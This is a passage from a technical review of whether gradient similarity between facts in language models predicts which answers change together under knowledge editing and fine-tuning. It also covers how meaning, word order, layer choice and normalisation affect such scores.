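If shared weights explain why an edit changes other answers that should change, they should also explain why it changes answers that shouldn't, since the same weight update causes both. Qin and colleagues looked at the two RippleEdits tests in which the answer should stay the same. One covers other objects of the edited relation, and the other covers unrelated facts about the subject. They found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability.

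They read this as confirmation that GradSim matters specifically where knowledge ought to change. It is better seen as a problem for their hypothesis. The plot of these answers has a vertical axis from −5 to 15, so at least some of them evidently changed, and if facts with similar gradients are stored in similar places, GradSim should have predicted which ones. Some explanations would leave the hypothesis intact. The GradSim values span a narrower range here than in the other tests, which tends to weaken correlations. Damage can also raise or lower an answer's probability, so a measure that keeps the sign may miss it. When Baser and colleagues reran GradSim on facts that should stay the same and ignored the sign of the change, they found Spearman correlations between 0.31 and 0.69.

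Another explanation is that the facts have similar keys. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) used MEMIT to edit pairs of facts in GPT-J. When both facts were about the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded significantly less often than when the subjects were different. The paper's explanation is that the key mostly encodes the subject, so a later edit interferes with an earlier one about the same subject, whatever the two facts are. The cosine similarity of the gradients can fail to predict this interference if the error signals differ.

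The June 2026 study by Huang and colleagues partly supports this explanation. For each edit, they built two groups of related facts, those that should change with the edited fact and those that should not. If the edit changes the president of the United States from Biden to Trump, for example, the first lady should change too, but the capital and the currency should not. They computed the cosine between the gradient of the edited fact and that of each related fact. They used the original answers, an unedited GPT-J and only the weights of the layer to be edited, which removes the ambiguity in the earlier paper. They averaged the cosines over each group and used the averages to sort the edits into three equal classes, from low to high.

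For most of the five editing methods, wanted changes became more frequent from the low gradient-similarity class to the high one. Gradient similarity was less strongly associated with unwanted changes. Key similarity showed a different pattern. Edits more often damaged facts that should have stayed the same when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key. Wanted changes were most frequent when the keys were moderately similar. Very similar keys could make them less frequent, apparently because one matrix can't easily return very different values for nearly identical keys.

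A likely reason for the asymmetry is that a wanted change requires the model to give one particular new answer, so the direction of the edit's push matters, and the gradient cosine contains information about direction. An unwanted change only requires the model to stop giving the old answer. A strong push in almost any direction can do that, and the similarity of the keys determines how strong the push is.

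Huang and colleagues describe the patterns they found as correlational, since they did not vary the similarities experimentally. Their averages show which edits spread more, but not which facts a given edit will reach. They left the gradient cosine out of the editing method they later developed because the cosine depends on the layer, the training objective and the editing method.

### Forgetting during fine-tuning

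Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, fits the theory better than ROME does because it consists of gradient steps. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* to test whether gradients predict forgetting. They gave five models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights multiple-choice questions from four collections, including MMLU (many academic subjects) and MedQA (medicine). They trained each model for 25 passes on the questions it had got wrong, then counted how many of the others it now got wrong.

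Yang and colleagues measured similarity as the dot product, not the cosine, between the gradients of questions a model could already answer and those of the training questions. A negative value predicts that training will raise the loss on the known question. Among the questions with negative values, they compared the third with the largest magnitudes to the third with the smallest. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 137 questions (49%) in the strongly negative third and 4 (1.4%) in the weakly negative third.

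Models forgot more questions from the strongly negative third than from the weakly negative third in all twenty combinations of model and collection, but the size of the gap varied a lot. LLaMA3.2 1B forgot all 91 strongly negative questions in a science collection and only 6 of the weakly negative ones. On MedQA, LLaMA3.2 3B forgot 32 strongly negative questions and 28 weakly negative ones. It forgot 101 MedQA questions in total, and the percentages imply that most of the other 41 were in the middle third, so it did not forget the questions with the strongest predicted conflicts most often.

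The sign of the dot product alone was not much use for predicting which questions the model would forget. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU, roughly 840 of the 877 known questions had a negative dot product (three thirds of about 280 each), but the model forgot only 188.

The magnitude may partly reflect the model's confidence, since gradients tend to be larger for answers given with less confidence. A model is also more likely to start getting a question wrong if it barely got it right before. The ranking could therefore put such questions at the top even if they had no special connection to the training questions. Comparing questions that the model answered with equal confidence would separate the two effects.

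The question format is another complication because the model answers with a letter or a number. The gradient therefore comes from predicting a token such as "B", not the name of a disease or a country. Training on a question whose answer is "C" could conflict with a known question whose answer is "B", even if their subjects are unrelated.

Yang and colleagues also include an intervention, which the editing studies lack. They compared ordinary training with methods that remove the conflict between the gradients. Two older methods, OGD and A-GEM, make the training update orthogonal to the gradient of the known questions. Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 188 MMLU questions with ordinary training, but only 6 with OGD and 4 with A-GEM. It also learned fewer new answers with these methods (128 and 129, instead of 168), but this doesn't account for the difference. The model learned only 115 with WSC, a method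 that doesn't make the update orthogonal, and still forgot 97.

Yang and colleagues' own method, Collaborative Parameter Learning, freezes each weight where the product of the two gradients is negative and trains the rest. The model then learned 168 new answers on MMLU and forgot none. Forgetting was zero in all twenty combinations. It was also zero with Adam, once they replaced the training gradient with Adam's actual update.

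The result of zero is less impressive because the method had access to the test questions. When the method could use only some of the known questions, the model forgot 46 of the remaining MMLU questions, compared with 110 under ordinary training. This large reduction shows that gradient conflict helps cause forgetting. The evidence that gradients predict which facts change together is therefore stronger for fine-tuning than for editing, although the fine-tuning evidence concerns whole sets of questions rather than pairs of facts.

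### What remains open about storage

The fine-tuning results don't suggest that conflicts between facts are confined to particular parts of a model. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on MMLU, the product of the gradients for known and new questions was negative in 52% of the weights, meaning they conflicted, and positive in 48%, meaning they agreed. The negative products added up to −1,851 and the positive ones to 692. Their sum, the dot product, was −1,159, which doesn't show that the gradients agreed in almost half of the weights.

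The division also changes with training. After Yang and colleagues trained the model on MMLU questions, the number of weights with a positive product fell by 12% for MMLU and rose by 13% to 21% for the other three collections. Whether two sets of questions conflict in a given weight therefore depends on what the model has just learned, which makes it a poor indicator of where the model keeps particular facts. (These are averages over hundreds of questions. Two individual facts might overlap in a much smaller part of the network.)

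None of these experiments tests whether two answers draw on the same stored item, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Testing for a shared item would require pairs of facts with equally high gradient similarity, and independent evidence that the model answers some pairs from a common item and others from separate ones. Changing one stored item should then alter both answers in the first kind of pair but only one in the second. If both answers changed equally often in the two kinds of pair, gradient similarity would still help predict side effects, but it would not reveal how the model stores the facts.

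## Do similar gradients reflect shared meaning or shared wording?

Similar gradients reflect both meaning and wording, to degrees that depend on the model. In weak language models, gradient similarity mostly follows wording. In stronger ones, texts with the same meaning tend to have similar gradients even if they are in different languages. Word order is the main exception. A model that predicts text from left to right can learn to produce B when given A without learning to produce A when given B, even though "A is B" and "B is A" share both their meaning and their words.

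### Translations and capital letters

A 2026 study of duplicated training data compared the gradients of texts that mean the same thing. Developers remove copies from training data because too much repetition makes models worse, and the study tested whether a model also treats a translation as a copy. The researchers altered each of 1,000 documents in six ways, three of them translations, and calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original and each altered version. They computed the gradient of the whole text's loss with respect to all the weights, and repeated the test on models of different strengths.

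A cosine similarity of, say, 0.5 is hard to interpret without a baseline, because the gradients of unrelated texts also tend to point partly in the same direction. The researchers therefore paired the documents at random many times and measured how far the altered pairs scored above the random ones.

In weak models, gradient similarity followed surface features such as language and capitalisation. In stronger models, the gradients of a document and its translation were more closely aligned. Qin and colleagues found near-zero GradSim between Chinese and English versions of a fact, but the two results are compatible because GradSim depends on one short answer, while a document's gradient combines the predictions of many tokens.

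The study didn't establish that translations act as copies during training. The researchers lacked the resources to train models with billions of weights, so they used exact copies as a stand-in for translations in their training experiments. Their only evidence that translations change together is therefore the similarity of their gradients.

### How much of a gradient is due to meaning?

The same study gives a formula for the similarity one should expect. It splits the gradient of a text into three parts:

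g = c + m + w.

Here c is the average gradient of all texts, m is what the meaning adds (the average over all wordings of that meaning, minus c), and w is whatever is left, which is due to the particular wording. If we subtract c from the gradients of two texts with the same meaning, they still share m. Their wording parts differ and cancel out on average, so the expected dot product is the squared length of m. Dividing by the average squared length of the gradients without c gives

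expected similarity = |m|² / (|m|² + |w|²),

where each squared length is an average over texts. In words, the expected similarity is the share of the gradient that is due to meaning.

Suppose that m has length 1, w has length 2, and all the different parts are at right angles. The expected similarity is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If c also has length 2 and we don't subtract it, two texts with the same meaning have a cosine of 5/9, or 0.56, and two unrelated texts have a cosine of 4/9, or 0.44. Most of the apparent similarity would come from c rather than from shared meaning, which is why the random pairs are necessary.

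The formula requires every text to have one definite meaning and different meanings to contribute unrelated directions. Neither assumption is quite true of facts. For example, "DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States" and "DiCaprio speaks English" have different but related meanings. The two wordings must also be independent of each other, but a document in capital letters keeps its original vocabulary and sentence structure, and even a translation usually keeps names and numbers, so the score may overstate the share due to meaning. Finally, the formula gives a ratio of averages, which equals the average cosine only if the gradients are about equally long, and it is not very informative about any single pair.

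Another problem is that the formula treats whatever stays the same across the particular wordings tested as "meaning". If every wording puts the subject before the answer, that order counts as part of the meaning.

### The same words in reverse order

Reversing a statement is a harder test because it changes the order but keeps the meaning and nearly all of the words. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on invented facts. Some statements put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others put the name first. Given a description, the model named the right person in 96.7% of cases for facts it had seen with the description first, but in none for facts it had seen only with the name first.

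The model gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the training set, even though it had seen 30 paraphrases of every fact, all in the same order. GPT-4 easily reverses a statement that appears in its prompt, so the models don't lack the logic. This failure probably also occurs with real facts. When Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on celebrities, it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could identify the child from the parent's name only 33% of the time.

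Gradients show the same asymmetry. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) scored training texts by their influence on a given answer, computed as a dot product of gradients with a correction for curvature. One query used the invented fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and only the name counted as the answer. Paraphrases had a high influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped substantially, and deleting the mention of his office from the reversed sentence made no further difference. The remaining influence was therefore due to shared wording, the string "Zorald Pfaff" alone.

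Translation pairs behaved similarly in a model with 52 billion weights. Grosse and colleagues report that, for a query asking for a Mandarin translation of an English text, reversing the order of the two languages in the training text reduced that text's influence at least tenfold. The drop is smaller in the example they print, from 0.116 to 0.030. But the Mandarin text alone scored 0.020, so most of the remaining influence did not depend on the translation.

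The split of a gradient into a key and an error signal explains why. The original sentence combines a key for the office with an error signal for the name, and the reversed sentence combines a key for the name with an error signal for the office. If the two keys have a cosine of 0.1 and the two error signals do too, the gradients have a cosine of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A paraphrase that keeps the original order might have a key cosine of 0.8 and an identical error signal, which gives 0.8. Shared meaning and shared words are therefore not enough for a high score, because the words must also play the same roles, as context or as answer.

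Grosse and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. A model starts processing the words it has already read in its lower layers, and works out the details of the next word in its upper layers. These layers have different weights, so training a model to produce "George Washington" as an answer doesn't directly change how it processes "George Washington" as a subject. The researchers caution that influence scores describe small changes around the final weights, so a model might still learn to reverse facts over a long training run.

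### Separate records or one-way storage?

A low similarity between a fact and its reversal could mean that the model keeps two separate records, or that it has one record it can use in only one direction. The GPT-3 experiment fits the second explanation better. After training on one order, the model couldn't answer the reversed question at all, so there was no sign of a second record. If a model answers both questions and the similarity is still low, two records become more plausible. The similarity score alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because even an answer the model doesn't know has a gradient.

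Some newer models can reverse facts, so researchers can look for a second record in them. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words, either alongside next-word prediction or in place of it. On invented facts about celebrities, BERT-Large, which sees the text on both sides of a gap, answered 86% of reversed questions correctly. Gemma-3 4B, which reads left to right, answered 45%. Both scored 0% when training never hid the name that came first in a fact, so that they never had to predict it.

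They then compared the activations inside the feed-forward layers just before the model answered. The activations for a fact and its reversal were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably distinguish the change in activations between a fact and its reversal from the change between a fact and some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as evidence that the model stores a fact and its reversal as two entries. The distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two questions have different answers. That alone would probably make the activations just before the answer differ, even if the model had used a single entry.

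Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, measured the gradients directly. A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in hidden tokens in any order. Jeon, Shin and colleagues trained a one-layer version on sequences in which a lower-case letter always came before its capital, then asked it to recover the lower-case letter when the capital came first. It succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases, depending on sequence length, compared with 0% for a one-layer left-to-right model. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the forward and reversed queries was positive throughout training. It was also positive in LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, after they fine-tuned it on facts about parents and children in one order. The probability of the right answer to the reversed question also rose, but stayed below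 the probability for the forward question.

This doesn't mean that the model stores a fact in a form that works both ways, because both queries in these experiments, "[blank] is B" and "B is [blank]", require the model to get from B to A. In the one-layer model, B contributes α × Y to the score of A, where Y is the stored strength of the link from B to A and α is the attention weight from the blank to B. Both queries use the same Y. The link from A to B is a different number, which the model learns when training masks B instead of A. The model can therefore learn both links from a single sentence through masked training, but each link works in only one direction.

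The formula also shows that two queries can share a record and still score low if the model has trouble reaching it from one of them. Jeon and colleagues prove that the dot product of the two gradients, for the weights that store the links from B, is positive and proportional to both attention values. If the attention value for B is close to zero in the reversed query, the dot product is too, even though the stored link is the same. The model's success with reversed sequences of ten tokens ranged from 11.5% to 99.8% depending only on how it represented positions.

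Changing the training data can also reduce the reversal curse in left-to-right models. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the fine-tuning data and raised a one-billion-weight model's accuracy on reversals from almost zero to 50%. Whether a fact and its reversal affect each other thus depends on the model's training, so a low score in one model may not hold for another with the same architecture.

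### German articles

German articles make it possible to keep the words fixed and vary the grammatical reason for choosing them. German has six singular forms of "the", and most have several uses. For example, "der" is the masculine nominative form (used for the subject of a sentence), but also the feminine dative and genitive form. If a model applied a grammatical rule, changing "der" to "die" in a masculine nominative phrase should involve different weights from the same change in a feminine dative phrase.

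In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) tested this on six models with 109 million to 3.2 billion weights. For each swap of articles in a given grammatical setting, they trained a small network on the model's gradients to produce an update that would make the swap, penalising changes in other settings. They then identified the 1,000 weights each update affected most and counted how many of them each pair of updates shared.

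When two updates swapped the same pair of words in different grammatical settings, they shared over 75% of these weights, compared with 38.9% in a control group. These figures are the highest overlap in each group, averaged over the six models. Groups with more pairs of updates tend to have a higher maximum, but this can't explain the gap, because the control group had six pairs and several of the other groups had only one.

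The control group's four updates cover the feminine and neuter forms in the accusative and dative, so some pairs make the same grammatical change with different words. For example, changing feminine to neuter turns "die" into "das" in the accusative, but "der" into "dem" in the dative. Even these pairs overlapped less than pairs with the same words and different grammar, so the words mattered more than the rule. Still, an overlap of 38.9% is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 1,000 weights out of millions would share almost none. Some weights apparently matter for nearly any choice of article.

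The updates also changed answers outside the setting they came from. In GermanBERT, an update that Drechsel and colleagues learned partly from feminine genitive phrases raised the probability of "die" there by 1.9 percentage points. It also raised it by 1.4 points in the feminine dative and 0.7 points in the masculine nominative, where "der" is correct. In text without articles, the rise was only 0.2 points. (They kept the updates small to avoid damaging the model.)

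This result goes further than the earlier finding that a shared answer word can raise GradSim. Here the answers are the same for different reasons, and which weights are involved depends mostly on the answer. Two facts that both end in "Poland" might overlap in the same way, even if they are otherwise unrelated. *The GRADIEND Python Package* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) reports the same pattern for articles in a multilingual model.

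But sharing weights didn't always lead to joint change. LLaMA, the largest of the six models, had some of the highest overlaps, between 82% and 92%, but showed less of this spillover. Drechsel and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely less on memorised word patterns. This is tentative, because they had to add an output component to LLaMA so that it could use the words after the article.

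### Stronger and weaker models

The shift from wording to meaning also appears in influence scores. Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that most influenced an answer about how a superintelligent agent would make paperclips. One of the most influential texts for a model with 810 million weights was only the word "paper", repeated. For the 52-billion-weight model, a similarly influential text discussed whether self-aware machines would hide their abilities to protect themselves.

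Small models, however, can also match sentences by grammatical structure. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used influence scores to study how models with only 67 million weights learn 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they excluded the sentences that contained it and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. These shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random sentences did, but they at least partly met the pattern's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. Models retrained without them lost a median of 12 percentage points more accuracy than models retrained without a random set, so the scores had identified sentences that helped the models learn the patterns.

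Dai and colleagues' choice of query may have helped. They used the difference in log-probability between a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one, and in a left-to-right model everything before the first differing word cancels. That removes much of the effect of shared wording from the score. Grammatical structure is also a feature of form, so the result doesn't show that a model this small can match meanings across languages. The gradients of small models do show some evidence of meaning, too. Drechsel and Herbold trained a network to tell positive from negative words by their gradients in BERT, and it could partly do so for words it hadn't seen, though less clearly than for the training words.

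The shift may occur because similar gradients help produce shared solutions. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that language models generalise because gradients common to many examples lead to solutions that work for all of them. If so, high similarity during training might be a sign that shared storage is still forming.

All this makes it risky to apply results from GPT-2 to current models. GPT-2 XL, one of the two models in the main experiment by Qin and colleagues, dates from 2019 and has about 1.5 billion weights. If its gradients mostly reflect wording, the correlation between GradSim and ripple effects measured in it may come largely from queries that share words. A stronger model might connect facts that GPT-2 does not, such as the same fact stated in two languages, and a map of side effects based on GPT-2 would miss those connections.

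*Small-to-Large Generalization* provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that changing the training data generally shifts the predictions of small and large models in highly correlated ways. But that result concerns the choice of whole training sets, and two models can respond similarly to that choice while still differing in which individual facts affect each other.

Stronger models are also still affected by some differences in form. The order effect was present in a model with 52 billion weights and in GPT-3, which has 175 billion, so a larger model won't necessarily give a fact and its reversal similar gradients. Outside researchers can't compute gradients for the strongest commercial models because the weights are secret, but they can repeat these comparisons on current models with public weights. Until they do, GradSim values from those public models are hard to interpret,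 because nobody knows how high unrelated facts with similar wording would score.

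## How much do the choice of layers and the normalisation change the result?

The gradients for the same two facts in the same model can have a cosine similarity of 0.9 or close to zero, depending on which weights researchers include and how they scale the gradients. Researchers have not agreed on which layers give the most useful scores, and most of the evidence comes from work on sorting training data rather than on facts.

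### How layers mix in a whole-model score

To get one score for a whole model, researchers usually join the gradients of all its layers into one long vector per fact. The cosine of two such vectors is a weighted sum of the cosines in the single layers:

cos(g_x, g_y) = Σ_l w_l cos_l, with w_l = |g_x,l| |g_y,l| / (|g_x| |g_y|).

Here |g_x,l| is the length of fact x's gradient in layer l, and |g_x| is its length over all layers. If the gradients of both facts are three times as long in one layer as in another, that layer gets nine times the weight.

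Suppose a model has two layers, and two facts have a cosine of 0.9 in layer A and 0 in layer B.

| Gradient lengths in A (x, y) | Gradient lengths in B (x, y) | Whole-model cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 1, 1 | 0.89 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.45 |
| 1, 1 | 10, 10 | 0.009 |
| 10, 1 | 1, 10 | 0.09 |

In the first three rows, only the relative lengths of the gradients in each layer differ. In the last row, the gradient of x is mostly in A and that of y mostly in B. The weights add up to 0.2, so the whole-model cosine couldn't exceed 0.2 even if the directions matched in both layers. A low score can therefore mean that two facts depend on different layers, or that they depend on the same layers in different ways.

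Gradient lengths differ a lot between layers. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured each layer's share of the squared gradient length on ordinary web text. In a model with 32 billion parameters, the output layer's share was up to 27.8 times that of the average transformer layer. If a model had 64 transformer layers and the gradients of two facts both had this ratio, the output layer would have about 30% of the weight in their cosine similarity.

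A score dominated by the output layer depends heavily on exact words, because that layer's gradient contains the prediction error for each token in the vocabulary. Ran and colleagues illustrate this with one constructed example, in which they compare seven candidate sentences with "The cat is sleeping on the blanket". Output-layer gradients ranked "Cat food, blanket orders" as more similar to it than "Feline dozing on coverlet". The order reversed when they used the error after it had passed back through the readout. GradSim may avoid the problem, since Baser and colleagues describe it as using the gradients of the feed-forward layers, but those layers can also differ in gradient length.

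Whether long gradients should count for more depends on what the similarity score is for. A step of plain gradient descent changes weights with long gradients the most, so a score that predicts the effect of such a step should include the lengths. For a ROME edit, only the similarity in the edited layer matters. If the score is meant to show where the model stores a fact, there is no obvious reason to favour layers with long gradients.

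Computing a separate cosine for each layer prevents the mixing. *Grad Detect* (2026), which describes a method for spotting false answers, compares gradients this way. In the example above, the two layers' cosines average 0.45 in every row. Averaging gives a layer with tiny gradients, which may be mostly noise, as much weight as any other, so it is better to report the layers separately.

### Early, middle or late layers?

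Computing gradients for every weight takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use only part of the model. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) recommended the word embeddings, the matrix at the bottom of the model that holds one vector per token, in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*. They based this on what they call the cancellation effect, in which training examples push the same weight in opposite directions, as often happens. If ten examples push a weight up by 0.1 and nine push it down by 0.1, the pushes total 1.9 in size, but the weight moves by only 0.1. The cancellation ratio is the first number divided by the second, which here is 19. Yeh and colleagues reason that such a weight has little to do with what the model learned, yet adds large amounts to the gradient scores.

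Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input, are an extreme case. In a small network that sorts news articles by topic, 102 biases accumulated more gradient over training than the roughly 21,000 other weights outside the embeddings. Yeh and colleagues got better scores when they left the biases out.

They judged the scores by case deletion. For a given test text, they removed the training texts with the highest scores, retrained the model and recorded how far its prediction of the correct class fell. In the news network, the average fall was 0.077 with scores from the first layer and 0.016 with scores from the last. The first layer's cancellation ratio was 1,863 and the last layer's was 2,966. They found a larger gap with a small BERT model that detects toxic comments. Removing up to 100 of its 50,000 training comments lowered the prediction by 0.100 on average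 if they chose the comments using word-embedding gradients, and by 0.013 if they used the last layer.

Only tokens that occur in both texts contribute to a word-embedding score. The score still depends on more than the number of shared words, because these gradients have passed back through all the later layers. In one example, the gradients for "not" in "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read" had a similarity of 0.34. The similarity was −0.05 when "I do not like him" was compared with a sentence containing "not only".

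Vitel and Chhabra tested the recommendation on larger models and a different task. They gave wrong labels to 20% of the training examples in eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of English tests such as judging whether one sentence implies another. After fine-tuning a model on these data, they scored each training example by how well its gradient matched those of correctly labelled validation examples. They then removed the 30% with the lowest scores and trained again. If the scores are good, most of the removed examples are mislabelled and accuracy improves.

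They repeated this ten times for each setting, using the gradients of one part of the model at a time: the embeddings, each quarter of the attention layers, or the classification head, which outputs the label. The table shows how often each part led to higher accuracy than other parts of the same model.

| Model, measure | Embeddings | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Head |
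|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, dot product | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| RoBERTa-Large, cosine | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, dot product | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, cosine | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, dot product | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B, cosine | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
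| Mistral 7B, dot product | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, cosine | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

The head came last, or tied for last, in every row, which agrees with the earlier finding about final layers. The embeddings came first only for RoBERTa, the smallest model, and only with the dot product. The table only partly supports Vitel and Chhabra's conclusion that middle attention layers are better. In Mistral, the first quarter of the layers did best with both measures, and the embeddings came a close second with the cosine. The Llama results are little help in comparing layers, because no method beat removing 30% of the examples at random.

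Their case against the cancellation effect is stronger. In the three models for which they report it, the correlation between a layer's cancellation ratio and the accuracy after filtering was between −0.3 and 0.3. In Llama, the head gave the worst scores despite an average ratio of 3.1, almost as low as that of the embeddings (2.9). The first quarter of the attention layers gave some of the best scores even though its average ratio was 8.4.

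Vitel and Chhabra also prove that a weight with high cancellation can improve the scores. Suppose a correctly labelled example pushes a weight up by 1 and a mislabelled one pushes it down by 1. The weight doesn't move, so its cancellation ratio is infinite. But a validation example that also pushes the weight up by 1 has a dot product of 1 with the correct example and −1 with the mislabelled one, so this weight separates them. The same applies to facts, since a useful score should include conflicts between them.

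The dispute may be partly about averaging. Vitel and Chhabra at first averaged each training example's scores over all validation examples and over the layers in a group. This allows a few large scores to dominate and scores with opposite signs to offset each other. They then tried a rule based on how often a training example was among the lowest-ranked. With this rule, the dot-product scores from Mistral's head rose from twelfth place to first among all the settings they compared. The head's gradients had evidently contained useful information that averaging hid. (The rule made cosine scores on Mistral worse.)

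The two studies also use different tasks. Case deletion is used to find the training texts that most affect one prediction, and filtering is used to find wrong labels, so the best layer may differ. Neither study tests facts, and their models predict one of a few labels, whereas a model completing "Warsaw is the capital of" predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens.

### Layer tests that are closer to facts

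In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tested whether gradient scores from mT5, a multilingual model, would rank sentences that state a given fact above other sentences. The embedding layer worked better than the other layers and combinations they tried.

However, sentences that state the same fact usually contain the same names, which gives an advantage to a score that counts only shared tokens. Such a score couldn't detect that a model connects a fact with its translation into another script, because the two texts may share no tokens except punctuation and special markers. A layer can be good for finding mentions of a fact even if the model doesn't store the fact there. In GPT-2, the first and last layers aren't fully distinct, because the same matrix serves as the word embeddings and the readout.

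Another way to choose a layer is to look for gradients that stay the same when only the wording changes. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of the same target examples, with small changes in wording or format. They used each version to select the 5% of a training collection with the most similar gradients. With gradients from the whole LLaMA-2 7B model, on average only 48% of the texts that appeared in either of two selections appeared in both.

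Gu and colleagues then chose one layer for each task, using a formula that scores layers higher for long gradients and lower for variation between versions. The chosen layers were always near the middle, from 12 to 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2 and from 18 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. The overlap rose to 56% in LLaMA-2, and from 40% to 47% in Qwen3. This is some evidence that middle layers respond more to content, though even there small changes in wording replaced many of the selected texts. The improvement doesn't show that the chosen layers store the content, since they were selecting training data.

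It would be premature to compute similarities between facts in only one favoured layer, and the choice of layer matters for hidden-state similarity too. If two facts have similar gradients only in the middle layers, that finding is more specific than a moderate score for the whole model, and other researchers can check it by editing those layers.

### Dot product or cosine?

Suppose we train on a fact with the gradient (3, 4) and want to know how this affects two others. The first has the gradient (0.3, 0.4), which gives a cosine of 1 and a dot product of 2.5. The second has the gradient (6, 0), which gives a cosine of only 0.6 but a dot product of 18. A small step therefore lowers the loss on the second fact about seven times as much, even though the cosine ranks the first fact higher.

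Each ranking is valid for a different purpose. The dot product is better for a developer who wants to know which answers will change. It is misleading for researchers who want to know whether two facts involve the same weights, because a poorly learned fact has a long gradient and can score high with almost every other fact.

Akyürek and colleagues describe a known problem in which a few training examples with very large gradients dominate the results. They measured its effect with the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a sentence stating the fact always comes first and 50 if one always comes second. Replacing the cosine with the dot product lowered the score by 33 points when they used gradients from the pretraining stage. With gradients from fine-tuning, the score fell by about 3 points, which was within the margin of error.

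Researchers who report a cosine can also report the length of each gradient. Readers can then calculate the dot product and see whether the facts with high scores are mainly those to which the model assigns low probability.

### Longer texts and answers

The length of a gradient also depends on the length of the text. Researchers commonly average the loss over the tokens of an answer, so the gradient is the average of the tokens' gradients. If these all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, their average over n tokens has length 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 tokens. Summing the losses instead gives a length of √n, or 10. The dot product therefore tends to be larger for short texts when the losses are averaged and for long texts when they are summed.

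Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *LESS* that this bias matters in practice. Their method selects training examples whose gradients are similar to those of a few examples from a target task. For BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, the examples selected by dot product had an average length of 19, compared with 101 for those selected by cosine and 105 for a random selection. A model trained on the dot-product selection scored 37.4 on BBH, compared with 38.9 for the random selection and 41.5 for the cosine selection. Selecting by dot product also led to shorter texts and lower scores on the other two target tasks.

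The cosine removes the factor 1/√n but not every effect of length, and in some searches of training text it still favours very short texts. Longer texts can also have a higher cosine even when they are unrelated. Suppose every token's gradient is the sum of a component of length 0.2 that all tokens share and an individual component of length 1, with all these components at right angles to one another. Two unrelated one-token answers then have a cosine of 0.04. For two unrelated answers of 25 tokens each, averaging reduces the individual part to a length of 0.2 but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the cosine rises to 0.5. In real text, tokens in the same text are related, as Xia and colleagues point out, so the effect won't be this regular.

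The benchmark that Qin and colleagues used contains answers as short as "Syria" and as long as "Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina". Differences in GradSim between such answers could partly reflect how many tokens the answers contain.

### Rescaling by the optimiser

Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's past gradients. This can change the cosine a lot. Suppose a model has two weights whose past gradients were typically 10 and 0.1. Fact x has the gradient (10, 0) and fact y has (10, 0.1), so their cosine is almost 1. Adam would turn y's gradient into the update (1, 1), because both entries are the typical size for their weights. The cosine between this update and x's gradient is 0.71.

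The result also depends on which fact the model trains on. Adam turns x's gradient into (1, 0), and the cosine between that update and y's gradient is still practically 1. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) describes LESS as comparing the plain gradient of a query with the Adam update for a candidate training example, which is a one-sided score of this kind. Such a score makes sense for predicting what training on x does to y, but it doesn't fit the claim that two facts are stored together, because that relation is symmetric.

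Akyürek and colleagues rescaled their gradients with the statistics of Adafactor, an optimiser similar to Adam. Without the rescaling, the mean reciprocal rank fell by about 7 points for the pretraining gradients and 4 for the fine-tuning gradients, although the 4-point drop was again within the margin of error.

Adam complicates research on facts in two ways. Its statistics come from training, and developers often publish a model without them. Xia and colleagues obtain them by fine-tuning the model on a random 5% of the data, but this changes the model whose facts we want to study. Adam also combines each new gradient with a running average of earlier ones. That average is the same for every candidate, so all their updates share a component even if their gradients don't.

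### The component that all facts share

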